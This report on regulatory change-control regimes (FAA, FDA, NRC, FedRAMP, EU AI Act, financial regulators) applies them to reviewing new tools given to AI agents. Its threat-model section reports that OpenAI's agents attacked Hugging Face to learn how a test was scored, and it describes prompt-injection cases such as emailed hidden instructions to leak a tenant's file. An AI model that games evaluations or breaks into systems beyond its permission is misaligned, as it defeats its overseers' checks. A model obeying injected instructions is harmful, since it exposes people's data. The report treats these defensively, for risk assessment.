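| FAA special conditions | A new design feature that existing safety rules don't adequately cover | The FAA, before certification | Protection from unauthorized access, a threat assessment, test results and procedures for the airline |
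| Section 524B | A submission for a new or changed device that is able to connect to the internet | The manufacturer judges whether a change needs a submission, and the FDA reviews the submission | A plan for handling weaknesses, processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and a list of software components |
| IEC 62443 | A new plant, or a change to its zones or the links between them | The plant's owner | A risk assessment for the zones and conduits, and protection that meets the target levels |
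| Cyber Resilience Act | Sale of a product with an intended or foreseeable data connection, or a substantial modification | Usually the manufacturer, with outside assessment for some listed products | A risk assessment, compliance with the security requirements, and support after sale |

In all four cases, the people who add the connection have to show that it is acceptable. Honeywell, for example, can't just point out that nobody has ever hacked a 757. The same rule would help with agents, because the person who wants to give an agent a new tool often knows the most about what the tool does and is keen to start using it. If other staff had to prove the tool was dangerous, they would usually be too late.

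Who should make the decision is harder to settle. The owner of a water works may lose a lot of money if an attack stops the pumps, and so has a reason to take the assessment seriously, although customers will suffer too. If the letting agency's assistant leaks bank details, most of the harm falls on the tenants, while the agency benefits from quicker replies. For systems like this, it seems better for someone other than the person who wants the new tool to approve the assessment, at least when the data is sensitive.

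The triggers also fail in different ways. The FAA's depends on skilled staff recognising that a feature is new in a way the existing rules don't cover. The FDA's is easier to apply but includes many harmless devices. For an organisation with a handful of agents and no security specialists, the FDA's approach is probably safer, because staff can more easily end an unnecessary review early than notice that a review is needed.

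### How agents differ from aircraft and medical devices

These regimes are mostly meant to keep intruders out. The FAA's proposed rule, for example, defines an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction as one that could affect the aircraft because of "human action resulting from unauthorized access", or from unauthorized use, disclosure or disruption of its information and systems. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks and signal jamming.

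Prompt injection would probably fit this definition if the FAA applied it to an agent. When a stranger emails the letting agency's assistant hidden instructions to send out a tenant's file, a person has deliberately caused an unauthorized disclosure, even though nobody broke in, since anyone may write to that address. The definition doesn't fit if the assistant confuses two tenants with the same surname and sends the file to the wrong one, because no intruder is involved. It also fits poorly when OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face to learn how a test is scored, because no person told them to do it, although the result looks like an ordinary break-in.

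Regulators consider accidents as well as attacks. The FAA lists user errors among the dangers in the Honeywell conditions, and level 1 of IEC 62443 covers accidental misuse. The FDA prefers the term "threat surface" to "attack surface", because a threat can put a device at risk without being an attack. A separate aviation rule covers equipment that fails by itself, and it requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. Medical device makers similarly assess safety and security risks in separate processes, and the FDA wants them to check that a control for one doesn't create a problem for the other.

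But these separate safety assessments rely on engineers working through the ways a machine could fail, which nobody can do fully for an agent. An assessor can borrow the regulators' questions about outside access, but also needs to ask what the agent could do with its tools if nobody attacked it.

The security levels in IEC 62443 raise a related problem because they describe an attacker trying to get in or move between zones, while a very capable agent is already inside. Suppose an operator protects the link between an agent and a payroll system to level 2, assuming that only people with simple tools will try to get through. If the agent can find new security flaws, as OpenAI's agents did, level 2 is too low even if a skilled human attacker is unlikely. The operator should choose the level based on both the outsiders who might attack and the agent's own abilities.

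The FAA has generally let applicants either isolate an aircraft's important systems or protect them from unauthorized access. Flight controls don't need passengers' web traffic, so a designer can keep the two apart. Agent operators often lack that option. The letting agency wants its assistant to read emails from strangers and act on them. It can limit what the assistant does next, but it can't isolate the assistant from strangers' text without giving up the service.

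The FDA lists a change to an algorithm, with no change to the device's software structure or connections, among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. This is reasonable for a device that calculates a heart rate in a new way, but it could be badly wrong for an agent whose model is replaced, because the model determines which instructions the agent follows. If the letting agency replaces its model and keeps every tool the same, the new model may be more likely to follow instructions in a hostile email, or better at finding unintended uses for its tools.

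The other big difference is speed. Honeywell applied in March 2025, and the FAA issued the special conditions more than 14 months later, whereas an agent can gain a new tool overnight. Organisations can't spend 170 hours on every such change, so they need a quick way to tell which ones should get a full review.

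## Deciding how much review a change needs

US regulators already use quick procedures to sort changes to cloud services, nuclear plants and medical devices. These are forms of change control, which is how an organisation describes, assesses, approves and records a change to an approved system. The people making the change answer a short series of questions. Depending on their answers, they can usually go ahead and keep a record, but sometimes they must first tell somebody or get a regulator's approval.

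Deciding how much review a change needs requires a baseline, meaning the version that somebody last formally approved. Regulators differ in how they choose the baseline, and the choice affects how much a system can change in small steps before anyone outside looks at it.

### Cloud services for the US government

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, certifies the security of cloud services that US agencies use. Companies used to need the government's permission before making a significant change to a certified service. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this requirement as one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate versions of their products for government. In February 2026, FedRAMP began letting companies notify their government customers instead of asking for permission.

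The current rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), date from 24 June. Companies that already hold a certification must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period, and can choose to start earlier. A company works through these questions in order:

1. Is the change significant? If not, the notification rules don't apply.
2. Does it move the whole service to a different certification class, the category that fixes its security requirements? If so, the service needs a new assessment.
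3. Is it routine and recurring, like installing ordinary software patches or updating firewall rules? If so, the company makes the change without a formal notice.
4. Is it transformative? A transformative change alters the service's risk profile, for example, or requires extensive updates to its security assessments. The company must tell its customers in advance.
5. If it is none of these, it is adaptive, and the company tells its customers afterwards.

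FedRAMP expects most changes that don't happen regularly to be adaptive. A small service may go years without a transformative change. The deadlines, in business days, are as follows:

| Type of change | Before the company starts | After the company finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | No notice |
| Adaptive | No notice | Notice within 10 days, including any new risks |
| Transformative | Initial plans at least 30 days before, final plans at least 10 days before | Notice within 5 days, another within 5 days of completing the security checks, and updated user documents within 30 days |

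In FedRAMP's examples, adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal customers' data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects this data differently from existing services is transformative, for example by connecting another company's service or training a model on the data.

Suppose a company stores case files for several federal agencies and has an approved AI feature that summarises them. It adds a newer model that runs on the same servers as the old one. The company can test and release the updated feature, then has two weeks after release to tell its customers. Later it wants to send recorded interviews to another firm's transcription service. Federal data would now go somewhere new, so the company must announce its initial plans six weeks before it starts and its final plans two weeks before. This gives agencies time to object or remove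 their interviews.

In both cases the answer depends on what happens to the data, so a far more capable model can still count as an adaptive change. This seems reasonable for a feature that only writes summaries, but less so for an agent that can also send email.

The rules make an exception for emergencies. A company dealing with an attack can make even a transformative change immediately, then send the notices and complete the assessment after the incident.

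### Changes to a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each nuclear plant to have a safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment, the accidents its engineers considered and the calculations that show the plant can withstand them. The owner keeps the report up to date, and it serves as the baseline for changes.

A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 lets the owner make some changes without the NRC's prior approval. The change must not require new technical specifications, which are part of the plant's license. The owner must also be able to answer no to eight questions, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out in legal language. In plainer terms, would the change:

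1. make an accident that the report already evaluates more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of an evaluated accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the report?
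6. create the possibility of a malfunction of equipment important to safety with a different result from any in the report?
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report relies on?

If any answer is yes, the owner must get a license amendment first.

The questions about known accidents and malfunctions allow a minimal increase, but the questions about a different type of accident and a different result do not. A change that could cause a new kind of accident needs the NRC's approval, even if that accident would do less harm than those already in the report. This makes sense because nobody has analysed the new accident yet, so the owner has little evidence that it would be mild.

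Several of these questions are harder to answer for digital equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, explains how to apply them in *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), usually called NEI 96-07 Appendix D.

Its main concern is a software common cause failure, in which one flaw disables several pieces of equipment that run the same program. For example, a plant may have two cooling units so that one keeps working if the other breaks, but if both run the same software, one unusual input could stop both.

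Under Appendix D, a plant's engineers deal with a digital change in three steps:

1. They screen the change by asking whether it could harm any function that the safety report describes. If it couldn't, they don't need to answer the eight questions.
2. If it could, they judge how likely a software common cause failure is. They look at the design, the quality of the development process and how well the product has worked elsewhere. The likelihood is "sufficiently low" if it is much lower than that of failures the report considers, such as a single component breaking, and comparable to that of shared failures it leaves out, such as maintenance errors.
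3. They use this judgement to help answer the questions about likelihood, new types of accident and different results.

Replacing an analog sensor with a simple digital one may pass the screening if engineers have tested it thoroughly and it has a long record of reliable use. Replacing the controllers of both main feedwater pumps with computers that run identical software does not pass. If the engineers still find that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely, the change doesn't need the NRC's approval under these questions. NEI doesn't allow engineers to make this kind of judgement when they replace the system that shuts down the reactor or the one that starts the emergency equipment.

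Appendix D's example of an accident of a different type also involves feedwater, the water a plant boils to make steam. The plant in the example has two feedwater control systems and a separate system that controls the valves letting steam into the turbine. The owner wants to replace all three with one digital system, but the engineers can't show that its software is sufficiently unlikely to fail.

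The safety report already covers a loss of feedwater, too much feedwater, a sudden closing of the steam valves and a sudden opening of them, but only as separate events. With one system controlling both the feedwater and the valves, feedwater could stop at the same moment as the steam valves open fully. The report covers none of the four such combinations. Under NEI's test, the change creates an accident of a different type if the engineers need a new accident analysis and can't revise an existing one. These combinations need a new analysis, so the owner must ask the NRC.

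The new accidents are possible only because one device now controls things that used to be separate, even though the owner hasn't given the plant any new equipment to control. Appendix D recommends careful review of any change that involves networking or shared resources, since such a change can remove a separation that the safety report relied on.

A malfunction with a different result is a failure whose effect isn't evaluated in the report. In another of NEI's examples, the report covers the failure of only one of two control room chillers. If shared software stops both, the room could overheat and disable the controls for the emergency cooling pumps. NEI uses this case to illustrate an increase in likelihood, but it also shows how a familiar fault can have a new result, because the chiller fails in the same way as before but its backup now fails too.

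The NRC is considering changes to 50.59. In June 2026 it accepted an alternative to the eight questions for some newer designs whose licenses rely more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different combinations of failures would cause an accident (Federal Register, 2026). In July it proposed letting plant owners use such estimates to show that an increase in risk is minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that owners could, for example, cite the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, together with safety margins and backup protection.

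The proposal would also let owners change some calculation methods without approval if they first have an acceptable program for checking the new methods (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule before the commission around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The rule was apparently not final by 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major reactor change completed under the same presidential order.

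Better estimates should help with the questions about known accidents, where "minimal" is otherwise a matter of judgement. They will help less with new types of accident, because an estimate can include only the combinations of failures that someone has thought of.

### Software changes to medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows the FDA that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It can't legally sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

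People can disagree about what "significantly" means. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which is advice and not law, provides a flowchart. Before using it, the manufacturer considers whether it intends the change to have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness. If it does, it probably needs a new 510(k), even if the effect would be an improvement. Otherwise it asks:

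1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer records its analysis and goes ahead.
2. Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA last cleared? If so, the manufacturer again records the analysis and goes ahead.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control effectively? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
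4. Does it create, alter or require a safety control that prevents serious harm? A new 510(k) is again likely, unless the change only adds to controls that were already effective.
5. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, a new 510(k) is likely.

If none of these settles the matter, the manufacturer considers some common problem cases, such as a complete rewrite of an important algorithm. If it still finds no reason to submit, it keeps its analysis on file.

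The FDA's examples show that similar changes can need different amounts of review. In one, a surgical robot has two sets of position sensors and stops if they disagree by more than a set amount, but the manufacturer finds that it stops too often. If the manufacturer lets the instrument's tip move further before the robot stops, it needs a new 510(k), even though its own analysis found the extra movement safe. If it calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the same limit, it only has to consider the remaining question about medical performance.

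In another pair of examples, a manufacturer wants a laboratory machine to process samples faster. Shortening the chemical reaction could make the results less accurate, so that change needs a new 510(k). Moving the samples into place more quickly doesn't affect the test, so the manufacturer can record the change and go ahead.

A manufacturer that checks only for changes that make its device worse would miss improvements that also need review. For example, a drug pump has one alarm for a blocked tube, and its maker replaces it with two that show the nurse which side of the pump the blockage is on. The FDA would expect a new 510(k) because the change alters an alarm that protects patients from serious harm.

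The FDA also recognises that engineers can't calculate the probability of a software failure with traditional statistical methods. If the manufacturer can't estimate the overall probability of harm, it should judge the risk by severity alone. It should also assess the severity before counting any new safeguards, so that a promised safeguard doesn't hide the effect of the change.

If a manufacturer decides not to submit a 510(k) and routine tests then produce an unexpected result, it has to go through the flowchart again and may have to submit one. Passing the tests doesn't remove the need for a 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety.

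### Comparing with the last cleared version

A manufacturer may release several versions of its software between 510(k) submissions. The FDA tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the device in their most recently cleared 510(k), not with the last release.

Suppose the FDA cleared a heart monitor that sounds an alarm within 10 seconds of a dangerous rhythm. Over the next four releases, the manufacturer adds filters to reduce false alarms, and each release adds two seconds to the delay. The manufacturer might reasonably decide that two more seconds don't matter. But the fourth release can take 18 seconds to sound the alarm, nearly twice as long as the version the FDA reviewed. The manufacturer should notice the problem if it compares that release with the cleared version.

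The same principle applies to changes made at the same time, which the manufacturer assesses separately and then together. When the manufacturer submits a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier changes that didn't need one, if they concern things that the original submission would have covered. This lets the FDA see how the device has changed in the meantime.

The nuclear baseline moves more easily. Under 50.59, the owner compares a change with the updated safety report, which, according to the eCFR text, includes changes resulting from the owner's own earlier evaluations. Several minimal increases could therefore add up, at least in principle, without any of them needing the NRC's approval. FedRAMP's notification rules also contain no instruction for companies to add up small changes. The FDA's baseline rule takes more work, since somebody has to keep the cleared specification and test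 against it, but it seems the best of the three at catching gradual drift.

### Approving future changes in advance

Under the 2017 flowchart, an improvement to an algorithm that detects dangerous heart rhythms needs a new 510(k) if it affects which rhythms the algorithm detects. This is awkward for makers of machine-learning software, who may want to retrain it several times a year. They can avoid repeated submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the FDA to approve in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

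The FDA completed its first final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. It asks for three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and how they should affect the device's performance.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
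3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose the maker of a heart monitor expects to retrain its algorithm as it collects recordings from more hospitals. The maker's plan describes only this kind of change. The protocol requires the retrained algorithm to detect at least 95% of dangerous rhythms in recordings that the maker keeps out of the training data. The impact assessment notes that retraining might make the algorithm worse for patients with pacemakers, so the protocol also includes a separate test for them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the monitor.

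A year later the maker retrains the algorithm, and it detects 96% overall and passes the pacemaker test. The maker can record the results and release the update without a new 510(k). If the algorithm had detected only 94%, the maker couldn't release it under the plan. If the maker wanted the monitor to diagnose heart failure too, that change would be outside the plan and would need its own review.

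The plan works best when the manufacturer knows what it wants to change and can write a test for it. The maker of the heart monitor can do both, but a plan that asked the FDA to approve "improvements to the model" would give a reviewer almost nothing to assess. This limit also applies to language model agents. An operator can describe a replacement model in advance much more easily than it can list what the agent might do with an unfamiliar tool.

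Another drawback of approval in advance is that the FDA assesses the plan with what it knows at the time. Doctors may be using the device differently by the time the manufacturer makes the change, so the tests in the plan could measure the wrong thing. An expiry date for the plan would reduce this problem but would bring back some of the paperwork the plan was supposed to save.

### Who decides, when, and what they record

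The four procedures divide the decisions between the regulator and the party making the change in different ways:

| Procedure | Who decides | When | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP notification | The cloud company sorts the change, and a class change needs a new assessment | The company sorts before the change, and tells customers in advance only if it is transformative | The reasons for the category, a business or security impact analysis, the plan and the approver's name and title |
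| 10 CFR 50.59 | The plant's owner, or the NRC if any of the eight answers is yes | Before the change, with a summary to the NRC at least every 24 months | A written evaluation explaining why the change needed no license amendment |
| 510(k) flowchart | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the change needs a new 510(k) | Before the manufacturer sells the changed device | The manufacturer's analysis, which FDA investigators can ask to see |
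| Predetermined change control plan | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer decides whether a later change fits it | The FDA decides before the change, possibly years before | The approved plan and the results of the tests it requires |

These records must be kept for very different periods. A nuclear plant's owner must keep records of changes to the plant until its license ends, which may be decades later, and records of changes to procedures for five years. A cloud company has to keep only the last 12 months of notices available with its certification data. A shorter period is understandable because cloud services change much faster than power stations, but an investigator who discovers a leak that began two years ago may need a notice that the company no longer has to keep available.

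FedRAMP requires companies to publish their notices and related audit records both in a form people can read and in JSON, which programs can read easily. An agency with dozens of cloud services could search the JSON for every change that involved AI.

### When the party making the change sorts it

In all of these procedures, the party that wants to make the change usually decides how serious it is. FedRAMP's *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, a draft from May 2025, called the cloud company "solely responsible" for this decision. Choosing a less serious category saves the company time and money. Honest staff can also misjudge a change, especially one they designed and are confident will work.

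Regulators let a company classify its own changes first, partly because requiring permission for every significant change is slow. Government customers may wait months for a new feature or a security improvement. The company also knows its own system better than an outside reviewer does. These are good reasons to let the company go first, but they don't justify accepting its classification without checking it.

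FedRAMP relies mainly on records and the threat of closer supervision. A company must record how it sorted each potential significant change and show the record to FedRAMP on request. FedRAMP can make a company under a formal corrective action plan delay its changes or get them approved in advance. This gives companies a reason to sort changes carefully, although FedRAMP first has to discover that something is wrong.

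The rules on outside review are weaker. FedRAMP recommends that an independent assessor look at a transformative change before it starts, if a person needs to check the security decisions. But by then the company has already decided that the change is transformative. A second opinion is most needed when the company has wrongly called a change adaptive or routine, and the 2025 draft told companies they didn't need to consult an assessor about adaptive changes.

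The NRC asks for a written evaluation of each change the owner makes under 50.59, and its inspectors check a sample of these evaluations. This is a better safeguard because inspectors look at changes that the owner decided not to submit for approval. But inspectors can miss problems. Southern California Edison used 50.59 when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant, and sought the NRC's approval only for some related changes to the license. In January 2012 one of the new generators leaked because its tubes had worn out far too early, and the company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed an opportunity in a 2009 inspection to question the company's evaluation. In a full license review, more engineers outside the company would have looked at the design, though they might not have found the fault.

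The FDA can inspect a manufacturer's records, and its baseline rule makes it harder to hide a large change in a series of small ones. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA also agrees to the tests and pass marks before the results are known, so the manufacturer can't lower a pass mark after a disappointing test. But the manufacturer still decides whether a change falls within the plan, and it usually runs the tests itself.

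Clearer questions would also help. NEI acknowledges that plants had not applied its 2002 guidance on digital changes consistently or thoroughly, which had worried the NRC. So the problem had lasted for years, even in an industry with many specialists and close supervision. FedRAMP had similar concerns about its 2025 draft, which defined a transformative change as one that "profoundly affects" a service. It asked the public whether reasonable people could apply its advice on major components consistently.

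The AI examples, which FedRAMP added after that draft, are easier to apply. Engineers might disagree about whether a change is profound, but they can look up whether it sends federal data to another company. An outsider can later check a factual answer like that without guessing what the engineers were thinking.

Classifying changes will always take some judgement, and an organisation can test how reliable its judgement is. Once a month, someone who had no part in the changes could reclassify a few that staff had called routine, without seeing the original answers. If the two sets of answers often differ, either the questions are unclear or staff have been too lenient with their own changes.

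## Finding which AI rules and developer policies apply

After an organisation has listed what its agent can reach and decided how much review a change needs, it still has to work out which laws and developer policies cover the changed system. Legislators and AI developers mostly classify AI systems by their use or by the model's capabilities, while some financial regulators look at what a system has permission to do. Adding a tool can therefore change a system's status under one rule but not another.

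### The EU AI Act's classes

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems into four groups:

- Prohibited practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause them significant harm.
- High-risk systems, whose providers must meet requirements on risk management, data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
- Systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must know that they are dealing with AI.
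- All other systems, which face few or no rules.

A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside assessment under EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also generally high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III of the Act. That list includes ranking job applicants, marking exams, judging whether people are creditworthy, and pricing life and health insurance. The intended use is the one the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

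Adding a browser doesn't usually change the intended use. If the letting agency were in the EU, its assistant could gain web search, email and the tenant database without becoming high-risk, because answering tenants' questions isn't on the list of high-risk uses. But if the agency used the offline drafter to judge from applicants' bank statements whether they could be trusted to pay the rent, the drafter would probably be assessing creditworthiness, which would make it high-risk even without tools.

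Tools can still affect which rules apply in borderline cases. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor work within an Annex III use, such as a program that puts CVs into a standard format for a recruiter. If the recruiter then lets the program email rejections to applicants who lack a qualification, the program is making decisions, and the exemption probably no longer applies. Giving a system an email account can also trigger the transparency duties. The letting agency's drafter wrote for staff, who knew it was an AI system, but tenants who write to the new assistant may not realise that no person is answering.

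In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring scheme for companies' own agents, Liu, Saxena and Asthana argue that the EU AI Act fails to consider agents because it came out before they were common. This seems too strong, since the Act defines an AI system as one with some degree of autonomy whose output can influence physical or virtual environments, which covers ordinary agents. But the Act has no risk class that depends on an agent's tools.

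The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments keep the risk-based approach and mainly change deadlines, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The National Law Review reports that the duties for Annex III uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, calls it misleading to say simply that the EU delayed the Act, because the amendments also added two prohibited practices. The law firm COBALT notes that the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026.

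The European Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An assessor with a borderline case should check for a final version.

### When a change reopens the assessment

The provider of a high-risk system has to assess it before putting it on the market, and a later change can require a new assessment. The Act calls a change a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

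Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants from their CVs, then adds a browser so the software can look applicants up online. The purpose is the same, but the software now uses information that nobody has checked for bias, and an applicant could hide instructions to the software on a personal web page. Either problem could affect compliance, so the company would probably have to repeat the assessment. If it had planned for the browser and tested it the first time, it could switch the browser on later without a new assessment, much as the FDA's predetermined change control plans allow for medical devices.

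A customer takes on the provider's duties by making a substantial modification to someone else's high-risk system, or by putting a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use, even if the agent's supplier never intended that use. For example, an employer that tells its AI office assistant to rank job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any software.

These rules have two weaknesses for classifying agents. Providers assess their own systems for most Annex III uses, so the company that wants to add a tool also decides whether adding it is a substantial modification. The rules also don't cover systems that were never high-risk, so the letting agency has no earlier assessment to reopen, however many tools it adds.

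Under the amended timetable, a private company whose high-risk system is already on the market when the new duties begin has to meet them only if it later changes the design significantly. If the recruitment company added its browser to an older product in 2028, that change could bring the product under the Act for the first time.

### Tools in the rules for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, which are capable or widely used enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

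The Commission can also designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, its training data, the computing power used in training, the number of users, and results from tests of its abilities. When assessing abilities, the Commission can consider how autonomous the model is and which tools it can access.

This explicitly refers to tools, but it probably has little effect on operators. A model has no fixed set of tools, because each operator's harness supplies its own, so the Commission would presumably look at the tools the developer offers. Connecting a tool such as a browser doesn't make an operator responsible for the model either, because it involves no training. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used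 for the original training.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, gives tools a larger role. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta declined. For models with systemic risk, the Code treats access to tools as a possible source of risk, along with the model's autonomy and the amount of human oversight. Signatories should test a model with the kind of harness and tools they expect people to use with it. They should also run quicker tests at set points during its life, which can include when it gains new access.

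Each developer that has signed the Code gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update this report if it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds. Examples in the Code include a material change in the model's abilities because it has gained more tools, and a material change in how companies build the model into their systems. If the developer is making the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

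So a developer may have to reassess its model before giving its chatbot control of users' computers. If the letting agency connects the same model to its inbox, the developer doesn't have to do anything, because one small customer hardly affects the risks across the EU. The Code covers the tools that developers release, so it is up to the agency to assess the tools it connects itself.

### Financial regulators

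In the UK, giving an AI system a new tool can determine whether a company needs a regulator's permission to operate. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial firms, published its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) in late November. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange loans or make investments. The FCA tells companies to look at what their agents actually do. A company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation.

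Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an app that at first only presents financial information can come under regulation later, as its maker adds functions. Suppose an app explains in general terms how car loans work, and its maker then adds a tool that fills in applications and sends them to lenders. The maker would probably be acting as a credit broker and need authorisation, even though the model is the same.

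Firms that the FCA regulates remain responsible for their agents, including any they buy from a supplier. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank with no agents would still have to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has authorised it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. According to Business Quarter, the FCA's separate advice to consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and setting limits on what the agent can do.

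US bank regulators have been less definite. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of relying on models, such as the statistical formulas banks use to predict who will repay a loan. A footnote in the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

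Banks still need to govern agents, because the agencies tell banks in the same footnote to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The exclusion also matters less than it might seem. SR 26-2 is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Its reasoning is still useful for agents. The Federal Reserve and its partners point out that similar models at two banks can carry different risks. They judge how much a model matters by its purpose and by how far the bank's decisions depend on it. When a bank extends a model to a new use, they suggest analysing that use further and reviewing the existing controls. For the letting agency, this would mean a review when the drafter starts judging applicants' finances, but the advice doesn't clearly cover a new email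 account for the same work.

The OCC dealt with that problem more directly in November, in a framework for bank examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order, and suggests that a system's risk class may depend on the possible consequences, the degree of human oversight, and the "transfer of agency", or how much the bank lets the system decide and do. For example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026).

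Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that a bank may assess each use before launch and again after a material change. The bank could consider factors such as the scope of the agent's permissions and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions.

However, the OCC wrote this framework for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves, and that it creates no new requirements. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar resource. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use. Banks would be sensible to read these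 documents to learn what an examiner might ask, but none of them specifies which risk class to give an agent.

### Developers' own thresholds

The companies that develop the most capable models have policies for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both set thresholds for dangerous abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. The next threshold, "Critical", also requires safeguards during development.

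These thresholds apply to the model, but developers have to give it tools to test whether it meets them. A model that can't run programs may fail a hacking task it would easily complete with a command line, which an attacker would certainly provide. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical ability in cybersecurity refers to a "tool-augmented model". Anthropic likewise told testers in its 2025 policy to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve by building a better harness around the model. OpenAI's framework also covers new agents substantially more capable than earlier systems, and significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model.

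OpenAI applied this to ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025 with a browser, a command line and access to users' accounts on other services. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, its first High rating, and turned on the corresponding safeguards, such as monitoring for dangerous requests. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and described the decision as a precaution. Three weeks later it gave the same rating to the reasoning model in GPT-5, its next main model for general use.

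OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and the UK AI Security Institute said in December 2026 that its own tests supported that rating.

Such a rating is useful to an operator but incomplete, partly because it depends on the tools the developer used in its tests. An assessor should therefore note the rating, its date and those tools. If the operator's agent has access to something quite different, such as industrial machinery, the rating is much weaker evidence of what the agent could do.

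Developers also have usage policies, which customers accept when they sign up, and these work more like the AI Act. Anthropic's policy lists decisions about who can rent a home among its high-risk uses. For these uses, it requires a qualified person to review any output that goes to consumers. The letting agency could break this rule if its assistant chose tenants, whichever Anthropic model it used. So Anthropic classifies its own models by ability and its customers' products by use.

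### Use, ability or access

These rules differ on what a risk class should depend on. The table applies each approach to three changes to the letting agency's assistant.

| Change | Classifying by use | Classifying by ability | Classifying by access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff give the assistant email and the tenant database | No change | No change, if the developer tested the model with similar tools | Higher risk |
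| Staff have the assistant judge whether applicants can pay the rent | Higher risk | No change | No change, if staff paste in the documents |
| Staff replace the model with a far more capable one | No change | Higher risk | No change |

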